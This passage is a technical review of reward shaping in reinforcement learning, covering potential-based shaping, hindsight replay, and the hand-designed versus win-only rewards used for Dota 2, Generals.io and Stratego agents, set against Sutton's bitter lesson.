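| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
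|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for finding worms, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned its moves using a model learned from experience, but the model kept predicting food where the bird had eaten before, so the bird usually got stuck. Adding a reward for novelty made it keep checking the corridors, which a bird with a memory would have done without that reward.

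Potential-based shaping could not have helped in the same way, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. This bird needed to behave differently for its whole life to make up for a permanent weakness.

The best reply comes from some of the same researchers. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. At intermediate depths, the best reward sometimes helped the bird at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm in this grid, the designer's own measure worked perfectly, so no other reward could beat it. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would never need a different reward.

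This fits Sutton's argument well, because looking further ahead mostly takes more computation. But the bird that could not see the worm already planned far enough ahead and lacked only memory. In a longer version of that experiment, an agent that kept track of where it had looked ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird without memory, given its best reward. More computation removes the need for a special reward only if the agent's design lets it use that computation to overcome its particular limitation.

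Even when a better reward exists, a person may also struggle to write it. In the 2009 paper, an agent scored points for eating but could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and the best one included a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Only penalties in a fairly narrow range worked better than no penalty. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough, and a sensible designer could easily write one of these by mistake.

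Other rewards needed less precise tuning. Sorg and colleagues built one grid with a dark room where the agent lost track of its position, and another with a fan that blew it off course. In both, the best rewards discouraged the agent from going where its predictions were poor. When the researchers rounded the weights and used the same reward in both grids, the agent achieved 99% and 97% of the best possible score. A general rule such as "avoid places you don't understand" may be easier to write down correctly than an exact penalty for thirst.

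### Whose knowledge is in a language model?

Language models look like a success for the bitter lesson. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) reports that their developers call an idea "bitter lesson pilled" if it improves automatically as computation grows, and assume that language models qualify. Language models meet that definition, since adding computation has reliably improved them.

Sutton is less sure. In a podcast interview quoted by Rogers, he said that large language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge," and he wondered whether they would reach the limits of the available text.

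Sutton warns researchers against relying on their own knowledge of a subject, but he does not deal with the knowledge in training data, which Rogers calls a loophole in his lesson. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but text exists only because somebody wrote it, and its quality depends on why they did. In Rogers's view, text generated by a language model doesn't solve the problem, because the model learned from human writing.

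Rogers also notes that developers now select training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to an older style of AI, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Brooks had made much the same complaint about labelled photographs.

A good reply is that text is a very different kind of human knowledge from a handwritten rule. The people who wrote the text on the internet were not designing a language system, and the network learned the patterns in it with a general learning method, without being given grammatical categories. The success of language models therefore supports Sutton's advice against building in researchers' theories, but it counts against the idea that the best systems learn from scratch.

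Models will probably depend on people for longer in some subjects than in others. Rogers thinks this dependence is unavoidable wherever the thing being modelled is human knowledge. Self-play would not reveal what a French word means or what a country's tax law requires. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a computer can check many answers, so a model can practise on problems that no person has solved for it. Human text might then mainly provide a head start, but people still have to choose the problems and build the checks. Rogers cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that current reinforcement learning on language models takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

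## Can extra reward terms speed learning without changing the goal?

Designers usually add terms to a reward because the learner would take too long to find the goal by luck. How long that takes depends heavily on how much a mistake sets the learner back.

In a corridor like the earlier one, but with the goal 20 steps from the start, a learner that steps left or right at random takes an average of 420 steps to reach the goal. If it walks into the wall, it stays put. It needs 2 steps on average to leave the first cell, 4 to get from the second to the third, then 6, and so on up to 40, because the further it gets, the more ground it can lose. These add up to 20 × 21 = 420.

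Now suppose that any step to the left sends the learner back to the start, so it has to make 20 correct steps in a row. If reaching a cell takes E steps on average, reaching the next one takes 2(E + 1), because half of the attempts at the extra step send the learner back to the start. Making 20 correct steps in a row therefore takes an average of 2²¹ − 2 steps, or about 2.1 million.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, describe a puzzle with the same difficulty. The learner sees a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and flips one at a time to match a target row. It receives −1 for every step until the rows match. A standard learner could solve the puzzle with up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 arrangements. Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion, far too many to visit, so rewarding the learner for trying new arrangements would not help.

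### A bonus worth more than the goal

Take the earlier corridor bonus with every number multiplied by ten, so that the learner gets 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode (a single attempt at the task). With γ = 0.99 and two steps to go, finishing earns 1 + 0.99 × 11, or about 11.9. Stepping forward and back forever earns

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

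which is about 50. Raising the prize from 10 to 50 would make finishing the better choice again, but only for this value of γ. At γ = 0.999 the loop is worth about 500. In a larger environment the designer would also have to find every loop that pays.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. They rewarded the agent for making progress towards that place. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected the reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

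### Paying for changes in a score

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and found a form that avoids them. This is potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, called its potential, each step from s to s′ earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

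[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the same thing happens, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit. In both cases:

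shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The learner can't change where it started, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

In the example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal. Moving from two steps away to one step away earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01, and the final step earns a bonus of 1. Moving back from one step away to two earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98. From two steps away, the returns are:

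| Reward | Finishing | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.9 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer | 11.9 | 50.3 |
| Goal, plus the potential-based bonus | 11.9 | 2.0 |

Both returns in the last row are 2 higher than in the first, so finishing still leads by 9.9. The rewards for progress have hardly changed, but the penalty for stepping back removes the incentive to loop.

The proof has conditions that are easy to break in practice. The bonus has to use the same γ as the learner, and the potential has to depend only on the state, stay fixed during training, and be zero at the end of an episode. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.99 stands one step from two doors that both end the episode, with rewards of 10 and 5, and the designer has mistakenly given the second door a potential of 8. If the other potentials are zero, the second door is worth 5 + 0.99 × 8, or about 12.9, and the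 learner should choose it. Setting that door's potential to zero makes the first door the better choice again.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change, except rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. That knowledge can be enough in a particular task, which is why the simple corridor bonus did no harm at γ = 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

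### A bonus that acts like a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found another way to understand the result. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, the standard method called Q-learning corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

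r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

A learner that receives the potential-based bonus behaves the same way as one that receives no bonus but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) in each state s, provided both choose actions by comparing Q-values. When both take the same step, the first learner's error includes the bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second learner's error includes the same terms because its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current one. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and the gap between their Q-values never changes. Since the gap is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect how the actions compare.

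For this type of learner, a potential is a first guess about how good each state is. Experience can correct it, as it can a poor starting policy. Wiewiora suggested that designers with a table of Q-values should put the guess into the table instead of using shaping. Shaping might still be useful when the states are continuous, such as the angles of a robot's joints.

The best potential is the true value of each state, though a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. In the original corridor with γ = 0.9, this potential makes the total reward zero for every step right and negative for every step left, so the learner can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

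### The best policy may not be the one it learns

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and even a sensible potential can get in the way.

In the 20-step corridor, a designer might set each cell's potential to the number of steps already covered, so the cell before the goal has a potential of 19. The goal itself must have a potential of zero because the episode ends there. Stepping into the goal therefore gives a reward of 10 − 19 = −9, while stepping back gives about −1.2. Finishing is still better in the long run, but a learner that has so far accounted for only the next few rewards will avoid the goal. If training stops at that point, the learned policy will be wrong even though the reward satisfies the theorem.

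Minus the distance to the goal is a much better potential here than the number of steps covered, although the two differ only by a constant 20 in every cell except the goal. In Wiewiora's terms, counting the steps covered gives the learner initial estimates that are far too high near the goal, and it has to learn that everything else is worse than it estimated.

High estimates can also help, because they make a learner try everything. Wiewiora points out that when the starting Q-values are too low, the time needed to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a predictable environment, it grows only polynomially. The unforgiving and forgiving corridors differ in the same sort of way.

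*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes a case where learning failed although the best policy had not changed. Agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so it had to probe for the path and remember what it found. With a reward of 1 for reaching the end, five networks with different types of memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts.

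The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step, which by their analysis did not change the best policy. Every network's success rate fell to zero. For most of the training, the typical agent made no wrong steps because it stayed on squares it had learned were safe until time ran out.

Giving up may well have increased the agents' reward at that stage. An agent that succeeds in 15% of attempts receives an average reward of about 0.15 per attempt, and the penalty for 20 wrong steps is slightly larger than that. To do better, it would have had to keep taking penalties until it became more skilled. Adding a reward for novelty got the agents exploring again. In another environment, where the agents had no safe place to wait without a penalty, a similar penalty did not make them give up.

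The penalty was not potential-based, so this experiment does not test Ng and colleagues' formula, but it does show that preserving the best policy is a fairly weak guarantee. The researchers also tried two rewards given at many steps. Rewarding progress along the path raised the success rate to between 26% and 75%, depending on the network, while giving a small reward for returning to known squares lowered it to between 2% and 7%.

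### When a hint saves data

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), Gupta, Zhai and colleagues studied mathematically when a designer's hint reduces the experience a learner needs. They started with an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Without a hint, this learner may have to visit every state, because the goal could be anywhere.

The hint is a rough estimate of each state's true value, along with a factor β such that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. The algorithm explores less where the estimate is low and caps its own value estimates at β times the hinted value. It doesn't add the hint to the reward, so the results concern the usefulness of the knowledge, not the potential-based formula.

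The cap allows the learner to ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the best route is worth 10 and the hint gives a side passage a value of 6. If β is 1.5, the cap on the passage's value is 9, so the learner can soon stop exploring it and everything behind it. If β is 2, the cap is 12 and the learner has to explore the passage.

Gupta and colleagues measured the cost of learning as regret, the total return that the learner loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. The main term in their upper limit on regret grows with

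√(N × A × T)

where N is the number of states that the hint cannot rule out, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. Ruling out three quarters of the states would therefore halve this term. A better hint also lowers the limit by making the exploration bonuses smaller.

In simulated mazes, the hint helped relatively little when the goal was at the far end of a single corridor, because all exploration led the same way. It helped much more in a double corridor, where the learner started in the middle and could ignore the half without the goal. Hints with β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

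This suggests that human knowledge helps most when a task has many wrong directions that a person can easily recognise. But the researchers made their hints by distorting the true values, which no designer would have for a new task.

Some direct evidence supports potential-based rewards too. Molinghen and Lenaerts used one to reward agents for crossing the laser beams, and agents that received it without delay learned a good policy significantly faster than agents with no extra reward. But Gupta and colleagues report that practitioners rarely use potential-based rewards. Practitioners usually write bonuses by hand and accept that these may change the best policy, as the OpenAI Five team did for Dota 2.

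The potential can come from the learner instead of a person. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the learner's own value estimates, which improve as it trains. Early in a task with sparse rewards, these estimates are almost flat because the learner has rarely succeeded. The method therefore gives extra weight to the best outcomes, so that a few successes are enough to make the estimates rise towards the goal. It beat leading alternatives across more than 30 tasks, mostly in robot control, and also worked on real robots. Its training still used some human help, in the form of task demonstrations.

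A potential that changes during training no longer meets the conditions of the original guarantee. Li and colleagues keep theirs fixed during each phase of planning and training, and claim the guarantee only for each phase separately. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt the reward or other guidance during training. Researchers don't yet know how quickly the guidance can change without making the learner unstable.

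### Shaped rewards that failed on a robot arm

In the bit-flipping puzzle, a reward for getting closer to the target row is enough to solve the problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted a method that would work without such a hint, so they developed Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failed attempts. Suppose the target is 1011 and the learner ends at 0011. The learner stores the attempt twice, first as a failure to reach 1011 and then as a success at reaching 0011. The policy takes the target as an input, so what it learns about one target can help with others. With this method the learner easily solved puzzles of up to 50 bits, compared with up to 13 without it.

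They then tested it on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 at each step until the object was close enough to the target, and 0 when it was. A standard learner solved none of the tasks, but adding hindsight let it solve all three almost perfectly.

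Next, the researchers replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the object's distance from the target. Some used the distance itself and others the change in distance. The researchers also tried rescaling the rewards, limiting large distances, and encouraging the gripper to approach the object. No agent trained with these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight.

They suggest two reasons. The shaped rewards encouraged the robot to reduce the distance, but success depends only on whether the object ends up close enough. These rewards also punished the robot for moving the box the wrong way, which happens often early in training. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all, much like the agents that stopped looking for the invisible path.

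These experiments replaced the sparse reward with the new rewards instead of adding to it, so they don't test potential-based shaping. A potential-based bonus on its own would give every policy the same return, so there would be nothing to learn. The rewards for a change in distance had the same form as such a bonus, except that they left out γ, which was 0.98. They were therefore equivalent to a potential-based bonus plus a penalty of 2% of the remaining distance, and only that penalty distinguished good policies from bad ones.

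The experiments are good evidence that a simple distance reward can be worse than a sparse one, but weaker evidence against careful reward design. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that earlier systems that learned difficult manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards, such as one with five weighted terms for stacking bricks. They also think designing such a reward may sometimes be nearly as hard as programming the behaviour directly.

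*ARCHER* (2018), a follow-up that makes the rewards for hindsight goals larger relative to the real rewards, improved on the original method even with a shaped reward. But its final performance was lower with the shaped reward than with the other rewards.

Hindsight requires somebody to define the possible goals and how to tell which one a given state achieves. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box but harder when it is a tidy room. Human knowledge also helped with the lifting task at first. Half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found they could avoid this by placing some of the targets on the table.

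### The same knowledge by three routes

A designer who knows something useful could also put it somewhere other than the reward. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, compared three ways of giving an agent the same facts. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, with a reward only at the end. The facts came from a knowledge graph, which is a list of relations such as "key opens door". Syed used them in these ways:

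- Extra observations told the agent, for example, whether it was carrying the key.
- An action mask blocked the agent from picking up or opening any object unless the graph listed that action as possible for it.
- A potential gave points for carrying the key, seeing an open door and seeing the goal.

The main learner was a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The extra observations barely helped, probably because the agent already had most of that information, but the other two routes worked well. Syed also shuffled the graph, keeping the number of relations the same but linking the wrong things. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, so faster learning gives a higher score.

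| Route | Score, correct graph | Score, shuffled graph | Runs that solved the task, correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.39 | – | 21 of 30 |
| Action mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 26 of 30 |
| Potential | 0.65 | 0.45 | 29 of 30 |

The mask did slightly better than the potential when the knowledge was perfect, but much worse when it wasn't. When the graph contained only one of the three essential facts, the potential scored 0.53, while the mask scored 0.27, worse than having no graph. When Syed replaced all three facts with false ones, the mask scored zero because it blocked about 82% of the agent's chances to pick up the key or open the door. The potential scored 0.42, about the same as having no graph.

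Syed concludes that wrong knowledge does no harm under potential-based shaping, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The potential gave points only when the graph contained the correct relation, so a false fact mostly removed part of the bonus and did not steer the agent in the wrong direction. A misleading potential would still leave the best policy unchanged under the theorem's conditions, but it could make learning much slower.

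The conditions did not strictly hold here either, because the potential depended on what the agent could see rather than on the full state of the grid. The agent's view can change when it turns around. Syed acknowledges this but found no sign that it made the agent's final policy worse.

The benefit also depended on the learner. Syed repeated the experiment with Q-learning and a simple table of values. The mask helped again, raising the share of successful runs from 37% to 51%, but the potential made results much worse. In a separate test with five runs per setting, the solve rate was 53% without the bonus and at most 2% with any bonus size Syed tried.

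Syed's explanation is that the frequent bonuses varied too much for the table to handle. Wiewiora's result suggests another possibility. For a table, this bonus is equivalent to starting with estimates as high as 2, although the task's own reward is at most 1. The learner may therefore have spent its training correcting those estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the learner also failed with the smallest bonus, which is equivalent to starting estimates of no more than 0.4.

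## Does the benefit of a hand-designed reward fade with more training?

If a bonus is only a first guess about which states are good, experience should eventually replace it, and a learner without the bonus should catch up. Sutton's essay implies the stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back. A potential-based bonus shouldn't hold a learner back permanently, but most bonuses have no such guarantee.

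To test either prediction, researchers must train learners that differ only in their reward, and train them long enough to see whether the gap closes. This is expensive in a complicated game. The most useful evidence comes from two strategy games, Dota 2 and Generals.io, but only Generals.io had a well-controlled test.

### The reward behind OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per hero in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

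Berner and colleagues list more than 20 events that earned or lost points. These are some of them:

| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
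| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The weight for killing an enemy is negative because the gold and experience from a kill already earn a large reward. A hero that gained 1,000 gold early in the game earned about 6 points, more than it would get for winning, even though the weight per unit of gold is tiny.

The team then adjusted these points in three ways. First, it subtracted the average reward of the opposing heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides collected the same amount of gold, each hero's net reward was zero, so the two sides could not both do well by avoiding a fight.

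Second, the points for everything except winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and collect more of everything, so without this adjustment the learner would have concentrated on the late game.

The third adjustment, called team spirit, controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

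r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2.

Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the guarantee does not apply. One reason is that a hero kept its points for gold even if it later lost the gold, just as the corridor learner kept its bonus after stepping back.

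People helped in other ways too:

- As well as buying items, scripts chose which abilities each hero improved and which items it kept ready to use. They also controlled the courier that delivers items.
- During training, the team varied the shopping lists by adding items that people often buy for each hero. This was the only part of the system that used data from human games.
- The game has a powerful neutral monster, Roshan. Early agents always lost to it and learned to stay away, so the team gave it a random amount of health in each training game, which sometimes made it easy to kill.
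- The agents developed a habit of moving around as a group of five in one of the map's three lanes, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere. The team assigned heroes to lanes at random in training and took away 0.15 points for each second in the wrong one.

A later test found little benefit from the lane assignments. The team had written a sensible penalty for a real problem, but the agents apparently did about as well without it.

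### Signs that the best reward changed during training

The team's experiments with team spirit suggest that some guidance is useful mainly early in training. At the start, agents learned fastest with τ = 0, when each hero received only its own points, which made it easy to link those points to the actions that earned them. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon worked better. The team expected full sharing to be best in the end, since the heroes win or lose together, and raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the main run.

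The discount factor changed in a similar way. Berner and colleagues describe it by its horizon, the time after which a future reward counts for about 37% of its value. With a horizon of three minutes, a win 45 minutes away counts for about 0.00003% of its value. An agent with this horizon learns almost nothing about the opening from the final result, so it has to rely on the points for gold, towers and so on. The team had increased the horizon to 14 minutes by the end of the main run, so the same win counted for about 4%. In a separate test, a skilled agent improved when its training continued with a longer horizon.

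The detailed reward was good enough to train a very strong player, but it may also have kept training from finding a further improvement. While looking into a bug, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because both versions earned about the same total reward. Sutton's argument would lead us to expect this, though it is only one incident and a fairly small improvement.

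### Rewarding only the win in Dota 2

Before OpenAI Five, the same team built a bot for one-on-one games, also with a detailed reward. In one experiment, the team rewarded the bot only for winning or losing (OpenAI, 2018). It learned about ten times more slowly than with the detailed reward, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle. It reached a rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, on TrueSkill, a system that rates players from their results. The team's best one-on-one bot, which was trained with the detailed reward, had a rating of 90.

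The 20-point gap doesn't show that the simple reward had a lower ceiling, because the team did not match the two bots' amount of training. The win-only bot came from an experiment on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, while its rival was the best bot the team had produced. The stall is also weak evidence of a lower ceiling, since the bot later started improving again.

Berner and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test on the five-player game. They gave the win-only agent a one-hour horizon, so a win 45 minutes away still counted for about 47% of its value. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play is 0, a hand-coded bot is about 100, and the version that beat Team OG is 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so the agent was much stronger than the hand-coded bot but still much weaker than the version that beat Team OG.

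This result surprised the team. The agent needed much more experience than one trained with the detailed reward, but it learned a game of 20,000 steps from a single reward at the end. It coordinated fights well late in the game and was weaker at the beginning, as one might expect when credit for a win has to be traced back through so many decisions. The test suggests that the extra rewards, which the team called "important for successful training", made training practical with the team's resources but were not strictly necessary.

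One skill also appeared without the reward the team had written for it. In creep blocking, a hero stands in front of its own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy in a safer place. OpenAI taught this to the one-on-one bot with a special reward. Later, a team member left a two-on-two version training while on holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without that reward.

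The special reward for creep blocking therefore seems to have saved time but not to have been necessary for learning the skill. This is weaker evidence about the rest of the reward. The two-on-two agent had no reward for creep blocking, but it may well have had the usual ones for gold, kills and other progress, which would have made the skill easier to discover.

### Two agents for Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game that takes much less compute to simulate than Dota 2. In the one-on-one version, each player starts with a base on a grid and tries to capture the other's. Land and castles produce soldiers at regular intervals, and capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 soldiers. Players can see only their own cells and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each side has.

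Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, describe an agent that used a lot of human help. They selected 16,320 good games from 347,000 recordings of human play and trained a network to predict the players' moves. The agent then improved through self-play, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, plus a potential-based bonus. The potential was

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

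Each term compares the two players on a logarithmic scale from −1 to 1, and is 0 when they are equal. An agent therefore earned a bonus for gaining land, and lost it if the opponent took the land back.

After 36 hours of training on one GPU, the agent ranked among the top 25 players on the public one-on-one ladder. It also won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a strong bot built entirely from handwritten rules.

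The agent with reward shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 test games against the version without it. The unshaped agent had become too aggressive, spending most of its time gathering an army and launching attacks that good defenders could survive. The shaping bonus encouraged the agent to build up its land and army before taking risks.

The 71.9% probably overstates how much shaping improved the agent's general strength. Against the network that only copied people, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one 68.8%, a much smaller difference. The shaped agent may have been especially good at punishing the unshaped agent's aggression. A potential-based bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, so that aggression was a stage the unshaped agent had not got past, and perhaps would not have with that amount of training.

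In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the next agent without most of this help, starting from random parameters and using only the reward for winning or losing. The agent was first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder, from April to June 2026. It won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. It also beat the 2025 agent 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure.

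That score doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because almost everything else had changed too. The new agent had a different type of network and trained for seven days on four GPUs, using about 19 times the GPU-hours of the old agent's self-play training. The researchers had also rewritten the simulator, which ran about 78 times faster on the same processor and faster still on a GPU. The match does show that a strong agent no longer needed human games or shaping, at least with this much experience.

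### The controlled test

Straka and colleagues also ran the experiment that the Dota team had not. They trained eight smaller agents, each on one GPU, with the same network, maps and settings. Four received only the reward for winning or losing, and four also received a potential-based bonus for land and army. Both groups used the same four random seeds, the numbers that set the starting parameters and other chance events, so the agents formed four matched pairs.

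The researchers saved copies of the agents throughout training and made all 104 copies play one another, with 256 games per pair. They then calculated Elo ratings. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than its opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 150 points therefore corresponds to a score of about 70%, and a lead of 90 points to about 63%.

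| Training time | Average lead of the shaped agents | Direct games won by the shaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 150 Elo | 75% |
| 48 hours | About 90 Elo | 65% |

This supports the prediction that the benefit fades, but the pairs varied widely around the average. After 48 hours, the gap was 2 points or less in two pairs, while the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. With only four pairs, it is hard to know whether the unshaped agents in those last two were catching up more slowly or had stopped improving.

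The shaped agents were also slightly behind on average for the first 1,500 of about 10,000 training rounds. The bases were very close together at that stage, so collecting land may have distracted the agents from winning quickly. If so, the bonus began to help only after that stage, and its benefit may have faded later.

The average lead fell by roughly 60 points between 24 and 48 hours, as the amount of training doubled. If that continued, the lead would disappear after less than two more doublings. Each agent in the ablation played about 2.6 billion turns, while the full agent played about 40 billion, almost four doublings more. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not train a shaped version of the full agent. Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage "narrows further" with more training, but they don't predict that it will vanish.

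The shaped agents were still ahead on average when the test ended, so it does not support the stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back. This result is unsurprising for a potential-based bonus, and it is weak evidence about rewards like OpenAI Five's, which can change the best policy.

Shaping would have been the better choice for somebody with one GPU and two days. Straka and Schmid cited limited computation as a reason for using it in 2025. They dropped it about a year later, once a faster simulator and more GPUs let them train on far more experience. Sutton's essay describes the same sequence over a longer period.

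A general improvement to the training method helped about as much as the bonus. Straka and colleagues trained agents on only the most informative moves, those that turned out much better or worse than the agent expected. After 24 hours, these agents were 150 to 250 Elo ahead of agents trained on every move, mostly because each round of training took less time. The comparison with the bonus is rough because these ratings come from a separate tournament. The method uses no knowledge of Generals.io, and the agents in the reward test were trained without it.

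### What the win-only agent still needed

Straka and colleagues report that training directly on maps from the normal game with the simple reward alone was not effective. The bases on these maps are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent moving at random almost never captures the other base.

They solved this with a curriculum. In the first stage the bases were only 2 to 6 steps apart, close enough for an agent to win by luck. Each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent making random moves, the distance increased, through five stages, until it reached 17 to 28 steps. Starting the corridor learner next to the goal helps in the same way. Designing the curriculum required knowing that distance made winning rare, but it didn't require deciding how much reward to give for a castle.

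The agent also relied on a hand-built memory. Its network did not carry information from one turn to the next, so the researchers wrote code that recorded what it would need and added this to its view of the board. The record included:

- every cell the agent had seen, and the location of any base or castle it had found
- how many enemy soldiers it had last seen in each cell, and how long ago
- changes in the armies over the last seven turns
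- the opponent's total land and army over the last 512 turns
- the current position in the 50-turn cycle after which land produces new soldiers

Some of these were new. In 2025, Straka and Schmid noted that their agent had no record of when it had seen a part of the map or how many soldiers were there, and suggested that a network with memory could learn to track this. The 2026 agent got this information from handwritten code instead, so the researchers had removed human knowledge from the reward but added some to the observations.

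These additions give the agent more information without changing its goal. A record of enemy soldiers is useful for attacking, defending or bluffing, and the agent still has to learn which to do. The researchers also tried nudging the policy towards several handwritten strategies during training, and found no improvement. They did not test how much weaker the agent would have been without the memory features.

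### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, so at the start neither player knows which enemy piece is which. *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego at a superhuman level. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program beat Niemeijer, the four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1, with four draws. It used a fixed strategy throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next.

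Ataraxos learned Stratego from 163 million games against itself, in which training reinforced the moves that led to wins (Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego*, 2026). It had no database of human games to imitate (Spider's Web, *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady*, 2026). The network that arranges the pieces before the game learned only from whether each arrangement won or lost, according to notes on a lecture by Sokota that chrisg777 published in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

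People still designed how the program divides up the problem. A second network chooses moves, and a third estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses those estimates to generate several plausible arrangements and searches for a move that works well against them. The designers had to recognise that guessing the hidden pieces was a separate problem worth its own network, although the idea would apply to many games with hidden information.

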